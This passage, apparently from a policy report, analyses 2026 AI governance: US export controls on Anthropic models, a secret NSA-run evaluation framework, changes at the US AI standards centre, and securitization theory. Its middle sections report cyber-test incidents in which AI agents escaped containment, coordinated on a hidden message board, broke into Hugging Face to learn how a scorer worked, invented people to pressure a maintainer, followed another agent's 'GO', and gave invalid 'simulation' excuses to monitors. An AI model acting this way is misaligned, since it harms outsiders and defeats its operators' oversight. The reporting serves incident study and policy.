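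Lutnick had found a legal tool that Hogue-Spears's "ceiling" didn't allow for, but it didn't suit the purpose well. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter relies on two new claims. One is that an AI model can be a controlled technology, when the government had previously considered controlling only weights or code. The other is that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department had told industry the opposite about cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over such access. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued.

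Such letters are common for chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no precedent for one that covered every foreigner in the world. It also noted that the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons. Anthropic said the weakness was minor and that other companies' models shared it. If so, singling out Anthropic looks arbitrary, and some observers suspected a link to its quarrel with the Pentagon. But a way to unlock a model that writes working attacks would be a good reason to act quickly, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

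On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5, and more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to the model. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to give federal testers its future frontier models before release. Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, using a term from alignment research to describe a model's fit with government policy.

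### Voluntary in name?

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch in July. Google also let the government see a cyber model before releasing it that month.

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to licensing, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to a president controlling releases in secret and without a law. OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 reluctantly, which supports the licensing argument. But *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that on 24 June the White House was still publicly urging Meta to submit its models for review, which suggests that a large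 developer could stay outside the scheme at least for a while.

The order gave the agencies until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the framework. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. The official told reporters it was not classified but would not be published, because being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", The Next Web reported. The benchmark and the threshold are classified.

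OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies met in Washington to go through it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

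In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the administration to publish the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies had read them and that open-source developers largely had not. The administration had given the big companies a private preview, although Vance had warned in Paris that safety rules tend to protect "massive" incumbents.

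The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to the UK institute, which depends on early access to American models.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the most detailed criticism of the design. The NSA both decides what counts as a dangerous level of cyber skill and judges whether a model has reached it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. If the benchmark left out an important kind of attack, for example, every model good at that attack would pass, and the agency's own results would not reveal the omission.

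The Federation, a science policy organisation, wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. It doesn't ask the government to publish the benchmark. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. This would probably catch technical errors, but it would do less to protect against political pressure, because the centres rely on government contracts, many from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

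Its other proposal is for NIST to publish the criteria for "trusted partners", which the order does not specify. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, but not the other party's. Officials have not suggested doing this, but no published rule forbids it.

There is a reasonable case for some of the secrecy. Published test questions can end up in training data, and a company could tune its model to score just below a published threshold. A foreign intelligence service might also use detailed results to learn which attacks American defenders fear most, or to find unpatched flaws. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wanted the US centre to keep publishing, still praised the NSA's "world-class" expertise and supported its role.

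The case is weaker for the threshold, since companies can't tell when to come forward if they don't know what the threshold is. The case hardly applies to the framework, which describes a procedure and which the White House itself decided not to classify.

### Two directors and a pause in publication

The order doesn't mention the US centre, although testing frontier models was the centre's main job. Some officials complained that the White House was giving a new group work that the centre already did, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised by Gizmodo.

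The centre was in a weak position to object. The government had appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre in April and reportedly pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed in TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST then took over as acting director.

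Between those two departures, on 9 June, the *Journal* reported that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. The centre could still test models and share results inside the government. On 26 June Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on its findings and that its reports had steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

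Nobody has published the instruction, so its exact scope is uncertain, but it evidently didn't stop all of the centre's work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of an OpenAI model from the previous December, and its cyber skills matched those of an Anthropic model from February. The centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute appeared the same month.

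One explanation is that the pause applied only to models that companies had submitted for testing, which would exclude Chinese models that anyone can download. Another is that officials approved exceptions for reports that served competition with China. Either would leave the public with government findings about foreign models and none about American ones. By 8 November, ABC News was saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST has continued to publish draft guidance on how to test models, so the centre seems to have stopped publishing results rather than methods.

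### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The US centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

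Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that adopted the term "super intelligence" in November, defends it in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*. He says "artificial intelligence" covers everything from chess engines to spam filters, whereas "super intelligence" means persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several respects. The distinction is useful, but the September order removes it by applying the new term to all AI, including spam filters. The order also leaves officials without the ordinary word for the systems that Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks wrote about.

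The centre's six tasks stayed the same after the renaming, except for the new abbreviation on NIST's list. They still omit misalignment, even though Hammond's definition of super intelligence describes goal-directed agents, the kind of system alignment researchers worry about most.

The list also takes no account of what had happened since:

| Task, as in June 2025 | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
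| Serve as industry's main point of contact for testing | The centre has agreements with five large developers, but other agencies run the new framework |
| Lead unclassified tests of national security risks | The NSA controls the main cyber test, which is classified |
| Compare American and foreign systems | Two reports on Chinese models in July, then no more |
| Coordinate with other agencies | Officials report informally to the White House |

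### Closer to the White House

In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would mean April, the month Burns was dismissed. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had informally begun reporting to a White House office.

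Some people think this will strengthen the centre by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point. The centre was a small unit inside a standards agency when the Treasury and the NSA took over the most important part of its field, and its staff might have prevented that if they had taken part in the discussions. The White House also has more influence over companies than NIST does, as Anthropic found in June.

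The critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make these decisions. The centre's reputation with developers and foreign institutes comes from NIST, which has no stake in whether a particular model does well, whereas the White House is promoting American AI. Cairncross had already helped to stop the centre's public reports. By November, the centre's budget had still not grown.

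## July to December 2026: AI agents act against their operators' intent, and governments respond

In July 2026 OpenAI and the UK institute each ran a cyber test in which AI agents attacked outsiders without being told to. These were security incidents because the agents broke into other people's computers or tried to, but they were caused by failures of alignment and oversight. The agents pursued a test result in ways their operators didn't want, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them.

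### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

The agents got round both restrictions. They set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

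OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: two from METR (the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals) and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments just to get information for the others.

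OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to get the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they could already work out the flags. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, because they believed it would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had found its flag by the wrong route. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents were worried about, so the attack gained them nothing.

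OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the agents as fearing the scorer but still called looking up solutions online a "primary driver". The motive matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would stop an agent trying to get the answer key but would do little to stop one trying to fool the scorer.

Impossible tasks made things worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking another company was outside their task's scope, and a few refused to take part. One hesitated, then continued when another agent posted "GO", apparently taking this as permission, which the other agent had no authority to give.

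Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could redact their report. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. According to Axios, one of those agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators say they were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

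### The UK institute's own incident

The UK institute disclosed its incident on 4 August, but the agents had acted between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its researchers ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, with seven models. In ten runs, agents went outside the simulation and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

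In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that several cases had come close to causing harm and that human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute wanted to know what a capable attacker could do, so it had given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out of anything. The institute had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents behaved the same way in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

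The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour, staff had stopped all the runs. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months, while it made three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre:

- Researchers must justify giving agents internet access, which had been standard in its cyber tests.
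- Monitoring runs during each test and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Test designs assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and staff check that the task can be solved as intended.

On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations that week.

### From "security incident" to "misalignment"

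OpenAI's first statement called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "a significant security incident" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Three days after the statement, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the break-in marked "an important moment for AI safety". By late August, the company was writing about misaligned actions and possible loss of control, and the METR report used the term "misalignment incidents".

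The UK institute's language changed in a similar way. Its staff declared a security incident in July, and on 23 October AISI (2026) published a second analysis that looked at how "failures of model alignment" had contributed to the incident.

| | OpenAI | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| First public description | "Unprecedented cyber incident" | "Unsanctioned agent behaviour" |
| Later description | "Misaligned" actions; a "warning shot" | "Failures of model alignment" |
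| Work suspended | Training of its latest models; the largest planned run was still on hold in late August | Highest-risk cyber evaluations |
| Security measures | Stronger isolation, less internet access, monitoring of models' reasoning | Tighter internet access, monitoring during tests |
| Alignment measures | Training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Experiments on why the model attacked; advice to other evaluators |

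It was reasonable to call both incidents security problems at first, because security staff raised the alarm in each case and an intrusion has to be contained whatever caused it. OpenAI's handling of the early signs shows what can go wrong when an incident is described only as a security problem. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, after the agents had overloaded an internal system, a different group opened a security incident, closed a known vulnerability, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the system. The leaders of that response didn't know what the message board meant. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another message board.

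The problem involved security as well as misalignment. OpenAI later calculated that its existing monitors, which it had not been running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That warning would have left the agents less time to pursue the same goals.

Cotra said that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if their motives stay the same. She wants the same rules for every lab. METR has proposed independent investigations into root causes. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour, a step with no equivalent in an ordinary hacking investigation.

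### Did the model know the people were real?

When the UK institute disclosed its incident, it couldn't say whether Mythos 5 had understood that it was dealing with real people. If the model believed they were part of the simulation, the incident would look more like a misunderstanding than misalignment.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model in simulated copies of the original test. It frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

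Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. They also warn that invalid excuses make monitoring harder, since a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may find an innocent explanation. One limitation of the experiments is that the people in the copies really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even when its reasons were bad.

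Other incidents have more innocent explanations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also published a study of the UK incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as the institute's.

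On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that it was already building many of its alignment improvements into its next generation of models.

### What leaders said in September

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the General Assembly debate on 22 September by calling for the "responsible pacing of AI". He had a new brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI. Its title refers to "Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control", and it presents the Hugging Face incident as evidence. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) describes the brief as warning of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. On military AI, Guterres talked about "killer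 robots", which are a different problem from misalignment because a weapon can follow its orders and still kill people without a human decision.

President Trump spoke less than an hour later. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and dismissed the fear of losing control of it, comparing people who fear that AI will "kill us all" with those who had warned about climate change.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, took a third position in his own UN speech, which the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* (2026) described as an offer to lead international work on standards. The word "standards" is useful in diplomacy because governments can support them without agreeing on what the danger is. A standard could require companies to test whether agents stay within their instructions, or only to protect their models from theft.

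The UK institute's paper of 12 October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, relates more closely to the July incidents. AISI says it sets out the technical practices that frontier AI organisations most urgently need and how the institute will develop them with industry. The title, like Burnham's offer, contains neither "safety" nor "security", but the paper shows the institute's interest moving from what models can do to how companies develop them. The August incident report had given a reason for this shift, warning that harm may come from agents inside a lab that "take unintended action beyond their authorised scope" as well as from deliberate misuse by the public. This is a much wider view of the danger than that of the February 2025 press release, which focused on misuse.

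In September, Trump responded domestically to the incidents by asking leading AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact and undertake "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reports that the request followed accounts of AI systems eluding their makers' control, and that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. The White House has also said that Trump has asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks.

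OpenAI's response that summer gives some support to self-policing. Within six weeks, the company paused training, let in outside investigators and published a long account of its own mistakes, though no law required it to. But it had also missed the warning signs for weeks. A pact without monitoring depends on each company noticing its own failures and then deciding to report them.

### Three proposals in Congress

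By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would therefore go beyond the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, but they differ in how they would deal with unintended behaviour.

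Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on how companies supervise their agents would depend heavily on the evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

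The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, fits the July incidents best. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might have asked about the message board in May. It would also make developers liable for their models' "unintended actions" against third parties. That phrase describes what happened to Hugging Face, whether it was a safety or a security failure. Liability would be harder to assign in the UK institute's incident, because Anthropic had developed the model but a government body had turned off its filters and connected it to the internet. The draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

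The courts may act first. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The state blames the company's oversight, whatever the agents' motives were. OpenAI has admitted that its staff saw early signs in May, which is likely to matter in deciding what it could have foreseen.

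### Can the UK institute manage without legal powers?

On 24 September, days after the UN speeches, Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which points out that only legislation could give the institute the power to make companies share models.

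The voluntary arrangement has worked well in many respects. Taylor credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents. Companies have let the institute test models before release and with their filters off, and Anthropic and OpenAI helped investigate the institute's July incident. A company that hands over a model only because the law requires it might cooperate much less.

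But the September interruption resulted from pressure by the American government and had little to do with the companies' goodwill. A British law would not have removed that pressure. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but an American company facing contradictory demands from London and Washington might then launch later in Britain, or not at all. Such a law would also be hard to apply to a model that a company never releases from its laboratory in California.

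Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access to models. They suggest it help set requirements for British firms that test AI, and research verification and ways to trace what agents do. Several other national institutes already use its testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise it not to become a research funder, although it already runs the Alignment Project. Their plan would make the institute useful even during a quarrel with Washington. But it doesn't solve the access problem, because private testing firms also need models and have less influence over the companies that make them than a government does.

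A duty to report serious incidents might be more practical than a general power to demand models. In 2025, RAND Europe had recommended that governments consider such a duty for loss-of-control incidents. It would give the institute information about failures in systems it had never tested, though Britain would still struggle to enforce it against a company whose relevant staff and computers were all abroad. The institute would need to accept similar scrutiny itself. After its own incident, it said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, but that the scope of the review was still under discussion.

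## Does securitization theory explain the shift?

British and American officials were treating AI as a security matter well before AI agents broke into other people's computers in July 2026. Securitization theory, from the field of international relations, tries to explain how problems come to be treated this way. Its founders, known as the Copenhagen School, argued that a problem becomes a security issue when powerful people persuade others to treat it as one, and that this can happen whether or not the danger is real.

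### How a problem becomes a security issue

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver compared saying "security" to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. A government that calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Wæver warned that elites can easily use this right for their own purposes. During the Cold War, the communist governments of Eastern Europe regarded almost all contact between their societies and the West as dangerous, which gave them an excuse to restrict it. In 1989 the claim that this contact was a threat suddenly stopped working, because even the ruling elites had lost faith in it.

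Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the traditional link between security and survival but applied it to the economy, the environment, society and politics as well as to military affairs. An analysis in their style identifies four things:

- **The securitizing actor:** the person or body that presents something as a threat.
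- **The referent object:** whatever the actor says is threatened and must survive, such as a state.
- **The audience:** the people whose acceptance the actor needs.
- **The exceptional measures:** steps that ordinary politics would not allow. The book, quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, describes them as going "beyond rules that would otherwise bind".

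A speech that presents something as a threat to survival is a "securitizing move", an attempt that succeeds only if the audience accepts it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, notes that the audience may be the public, a legislature or another group with a stake in the matter.

Desecuritization is the opposite process, in which an issue returns to ordinary politics, where people can argue and compromise over it. Wæver usually preferred this and summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!"

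He also doubted that environmental damage belonged on the security agenda, because security had traditionally been about one side trying to impose its will on another, and pollution is mostly unintentional. The same objection applies to misalignment, and may help explain why officials found it easier to talk about criminals and spies. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a goal against their operators' wishes. That looks more like a contest of wills than pollution does, though it is unclear whether an AI agent has a will.

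### Speeches or routines?

Other scholars think the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to speeches. Didier Bigo, who studied policing and migration in Europe, argued that security issues emerge mainly from the daily work of police, border and intelligence officers. These officers compete for money and influence, and they interpret new problems to suit the tools they already have. Thierry Balzacq also stresses tools and practices. According to E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, he objects to treating securitization as a fixed verbal procedure that works once somebody performs it correctly. McDonald adds in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that focusing on the moment of the speech is too narrow.

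This rival account fits the institutes' history in several ways. The head of GCHQ was advising the British taskforce in 2023, and the US centre set up its national security taskforce in November 2024, before either institute changed its name. Competition between agencies also helps explain why the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than the US centre, got control of the main cyber test in 2026.

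Securitization theory doesn't explain why bias was removed from the UK institute's remit. Ministers announced that decision, and there is no public evidence that security agencies asked for it.

### When the threat is to humanity

Buzan and Wæver later used the term "macrosecuritization" for claims about threats to something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or humanity. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar, studied why such claims often fail to produce action. His dissertation compares 1940s attempts to put atomic energy under international control, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014, according to the abstract reproduced in a memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

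Sears concluded that the great powers decide the outcome, because no world authority can act for humanity. They may agree on a response if they see a common danger, but if each fears its rivals more, national security takes priority. He identified three factors that influence which view prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic advocates have over their audiences, and what political leaders believe about the threat.

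Sears died in March 2023, before the Bletchley summit, so the later history of AI is a test of his theory. The theory is difficult to apply here because he counted a case as a failure when states didn't do enough to reduce the danger, and people disagree about how much would be enough for AI.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the atomic bomb that builds on Sears's work, offers another explanation for these failures. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, argues that when the bomb was new, leaders disagreed about whether it endangered humanity, and that by the time they recognised the danger, giving it up had become difficult. Nuclear deterrence may also seem worth the risk in any one year, even if it is bound to fail eventually. The author thinks AI could follow the same pattern, with each new model bringing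 large profits and only a small additional risk.

### What researchers have found about AI

Published studies disagree about what AI is supposed to threaten, partly because they look at different countries. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Zeng examined official Chinese statements and argued that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology, the regime's concern for its own survival and tension with other great powers made this easier. Zeng warned that the policy could backfire by turning China's AI industry inward.

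Zeng later found, in *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), that the American chatbot's success had added fears about ideological control to China's fears about competition, and that the government responded with rules on generative AI. In China's case, security arguments therefore led to more regulation.

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the media. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and noted which codes appeared together. They distinguished texts about threats, which identify an enemy and justify emergency action, from texts about risks, which describe possible harms and recommend precautions.

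Biden's 2023 executive order was mostly about risk. Of the codes applied to it, 20.3% were "regulation" and 1.6% were "militarization". In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, the figures were 3.3% and 10.7%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Most of the technical experts' statements presented AI as a danger to humanity, though Aschenbrenner's essay was an exception.

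Most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered whether party explained the difference between the two government texts. They found the evidence inconclusive. A commission on national security was also bound to write more about armed forces than an order on domestic policy.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China. They measured which words appear near "safety" more often than chance would predict, using a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

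NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x, y) is the probability that words x and y appear within the same stretch of 15 words. A score of 0 means they appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they only appear together. The word most closely associated with safety was "health" in the EU (0.517) and "robustness" in the United States (0.383). For the Chinese *anquan*, it was "stability" (0.242).

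Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words for different things. This is a useful warning for diplomats, but the study can't show whether American language changed in 2025, because it combines texts from 2023 to 2025. "Education", "employment" and "finance" are among the most influential words in its American results, which suggests that Biden-era documents strongly influence those results.

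Bareis and Ackerl argue that stories about catastrophic AI have already influenced policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen repeated a statement by AI experts that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Quoting a warning gives it publicity and some official approval, but doesn't show that the audience accepted emergency measures.

### Four official texts

E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* reduces the theory to three questions: security for whom, from what and by whom? Adding the audience and the measures gives the following comparison:

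| | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Kyle's Munich speech, February 2025 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | 28 countries and the EU | The British technology secretary | The US commerce secretary | The US president |
| Who or what is threatened | People everywhere | British citizens, national security and human control of AI | American security and technological dominance | American networks and infrastructure |
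| By whom or what | Malicious users; models that don't follow human intent | Criminals and other malicious users; uncontrolled AI | Foreign AI; foreign regulation | People who use advanced AI for hacking |
| Who had to be persuaded | Other governments and AI developers | Allies and AI developers | AI developers | AI developers |
| Exceptional measures | None | None | None | A secret threshold, but no compulsion |

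The Bletchley Declaration was at most an attempted macrosecuritization. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* credits the summit with bringing long-term risks to the forefront, and the signatories accepted that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. But the declaration opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and merely encouraged developers to be transparent about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The governments were also much of the audience for their own statement, and their agreement on a common text doesn't show that they would have accepted a sacrifice.

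Kyle came closest to the classic language of securitization when he said in a speech that losing control of advanced AI must be avoided "at all costs". Few people seem to have noticed. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), published hours before the speech, described a move beyond "the more existential risks". Parliament received a written statement ten days later and didn't have to vote.

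The November 2025 proposal on testing models for child sexual abuse images came closest to an exceptional measure. It suspended a binding rule, but through ordinary legislation.

Lutnick's complaint that regulation had been imposed under the "guise" of national security resembles Wæver's warning about elites, though Lutnick then invoked national security himself. The audience hardly mattered, because he was reorganising a unit of his own department and the testing agreements were voluntary.

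Executive Order 14409 is the hardest case to classify. Its scheme is voluntary, and the exceptional measure came ten days later, when Lutnick restricted two Anthropic models in an unpublished letter that relied on export law rather than the order. In securitization theory, a public claim comes first, an audience accepts it, and an emergency measure follows. Here the government acted first, and outsiders had to guess what the claim was. Bigo and Balzacq's emphasis on agencies and their existing tools fits this better.

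### From humanity to the nation

The four texts could suggest that in 2025 governments replaced talk of a threat to humanity with talk of a threat to the nation. In Sears's terms, macrosecuritization failed and national securitization prevailed. His theory fits the United States fairly well, because leaders' beliefs and the perceived balance of power changed at about the same time. The new president saw AI mainly as a contest for dominance, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made the American lead look less secure.

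But the Biden administration had already set up national security testing, and the Bletchley signatories had promised very little on behalf of humanity. In Britain, Kyle kept loss of control as a concern alongside crime, and the UK institute expanded its research on loss of control. Sears's theory also explains less about Britain. In another paper, he measured eight leading states by their capacity to threaten humanity, including through AI, and counted only the United States, China and Russia as great powers.

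The two kinds of security can also support each other. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, a study of nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones (2025) notes that national security and the survival of humanity are often intertwined. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example that if the American government makes companies protect their model weights from China, the weights also become harder for terrorists to get. They also note that countries first gave up biological weapons for national reasons and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. The US-China channel for AI incidents, agreed in September 2026, could be a similar first step, but it is too early to tell.

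### Was June 2025 a desecuritization?

Lutnick's statement contained little urgency about American AI, and it left out Biden's instruction to test for autonomy. Trump had already revoked the reporting duty. This looks like a partial desecuritization of risks from American models.

Lutnick only partly desecuritized AI because he continued to treat foreign models as a danger. He also left more decisions to companies, whereas Wæver wanted desecuritization to return issues to politics by allowing open argument over matters that governments had closed off.

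Security was also an argument for fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what AI companies told the Trump administration as it prepared its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that economic and national security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". If a country's survival depends on winning a race, a safety rule that slows its companies can look like a threat. So the June statement relaxed controls on American companies partly in the name of security, which a simple choice between securitization and desecuritization doesn't capture.

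### Where the theory falls short

Securitization theory has no clear test for what counts as exceptional. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard Biden's reporting duty as normal politics, because drug and aviation companies face similar rules. Others could call it exceptional, because the president used a defence law instead of asking Congress for a new one. Trump's 2026 order imposed no duty but created a secret threshold. Which measure seems more exceptional depends on whether one cares more about compulsion or secrecy.

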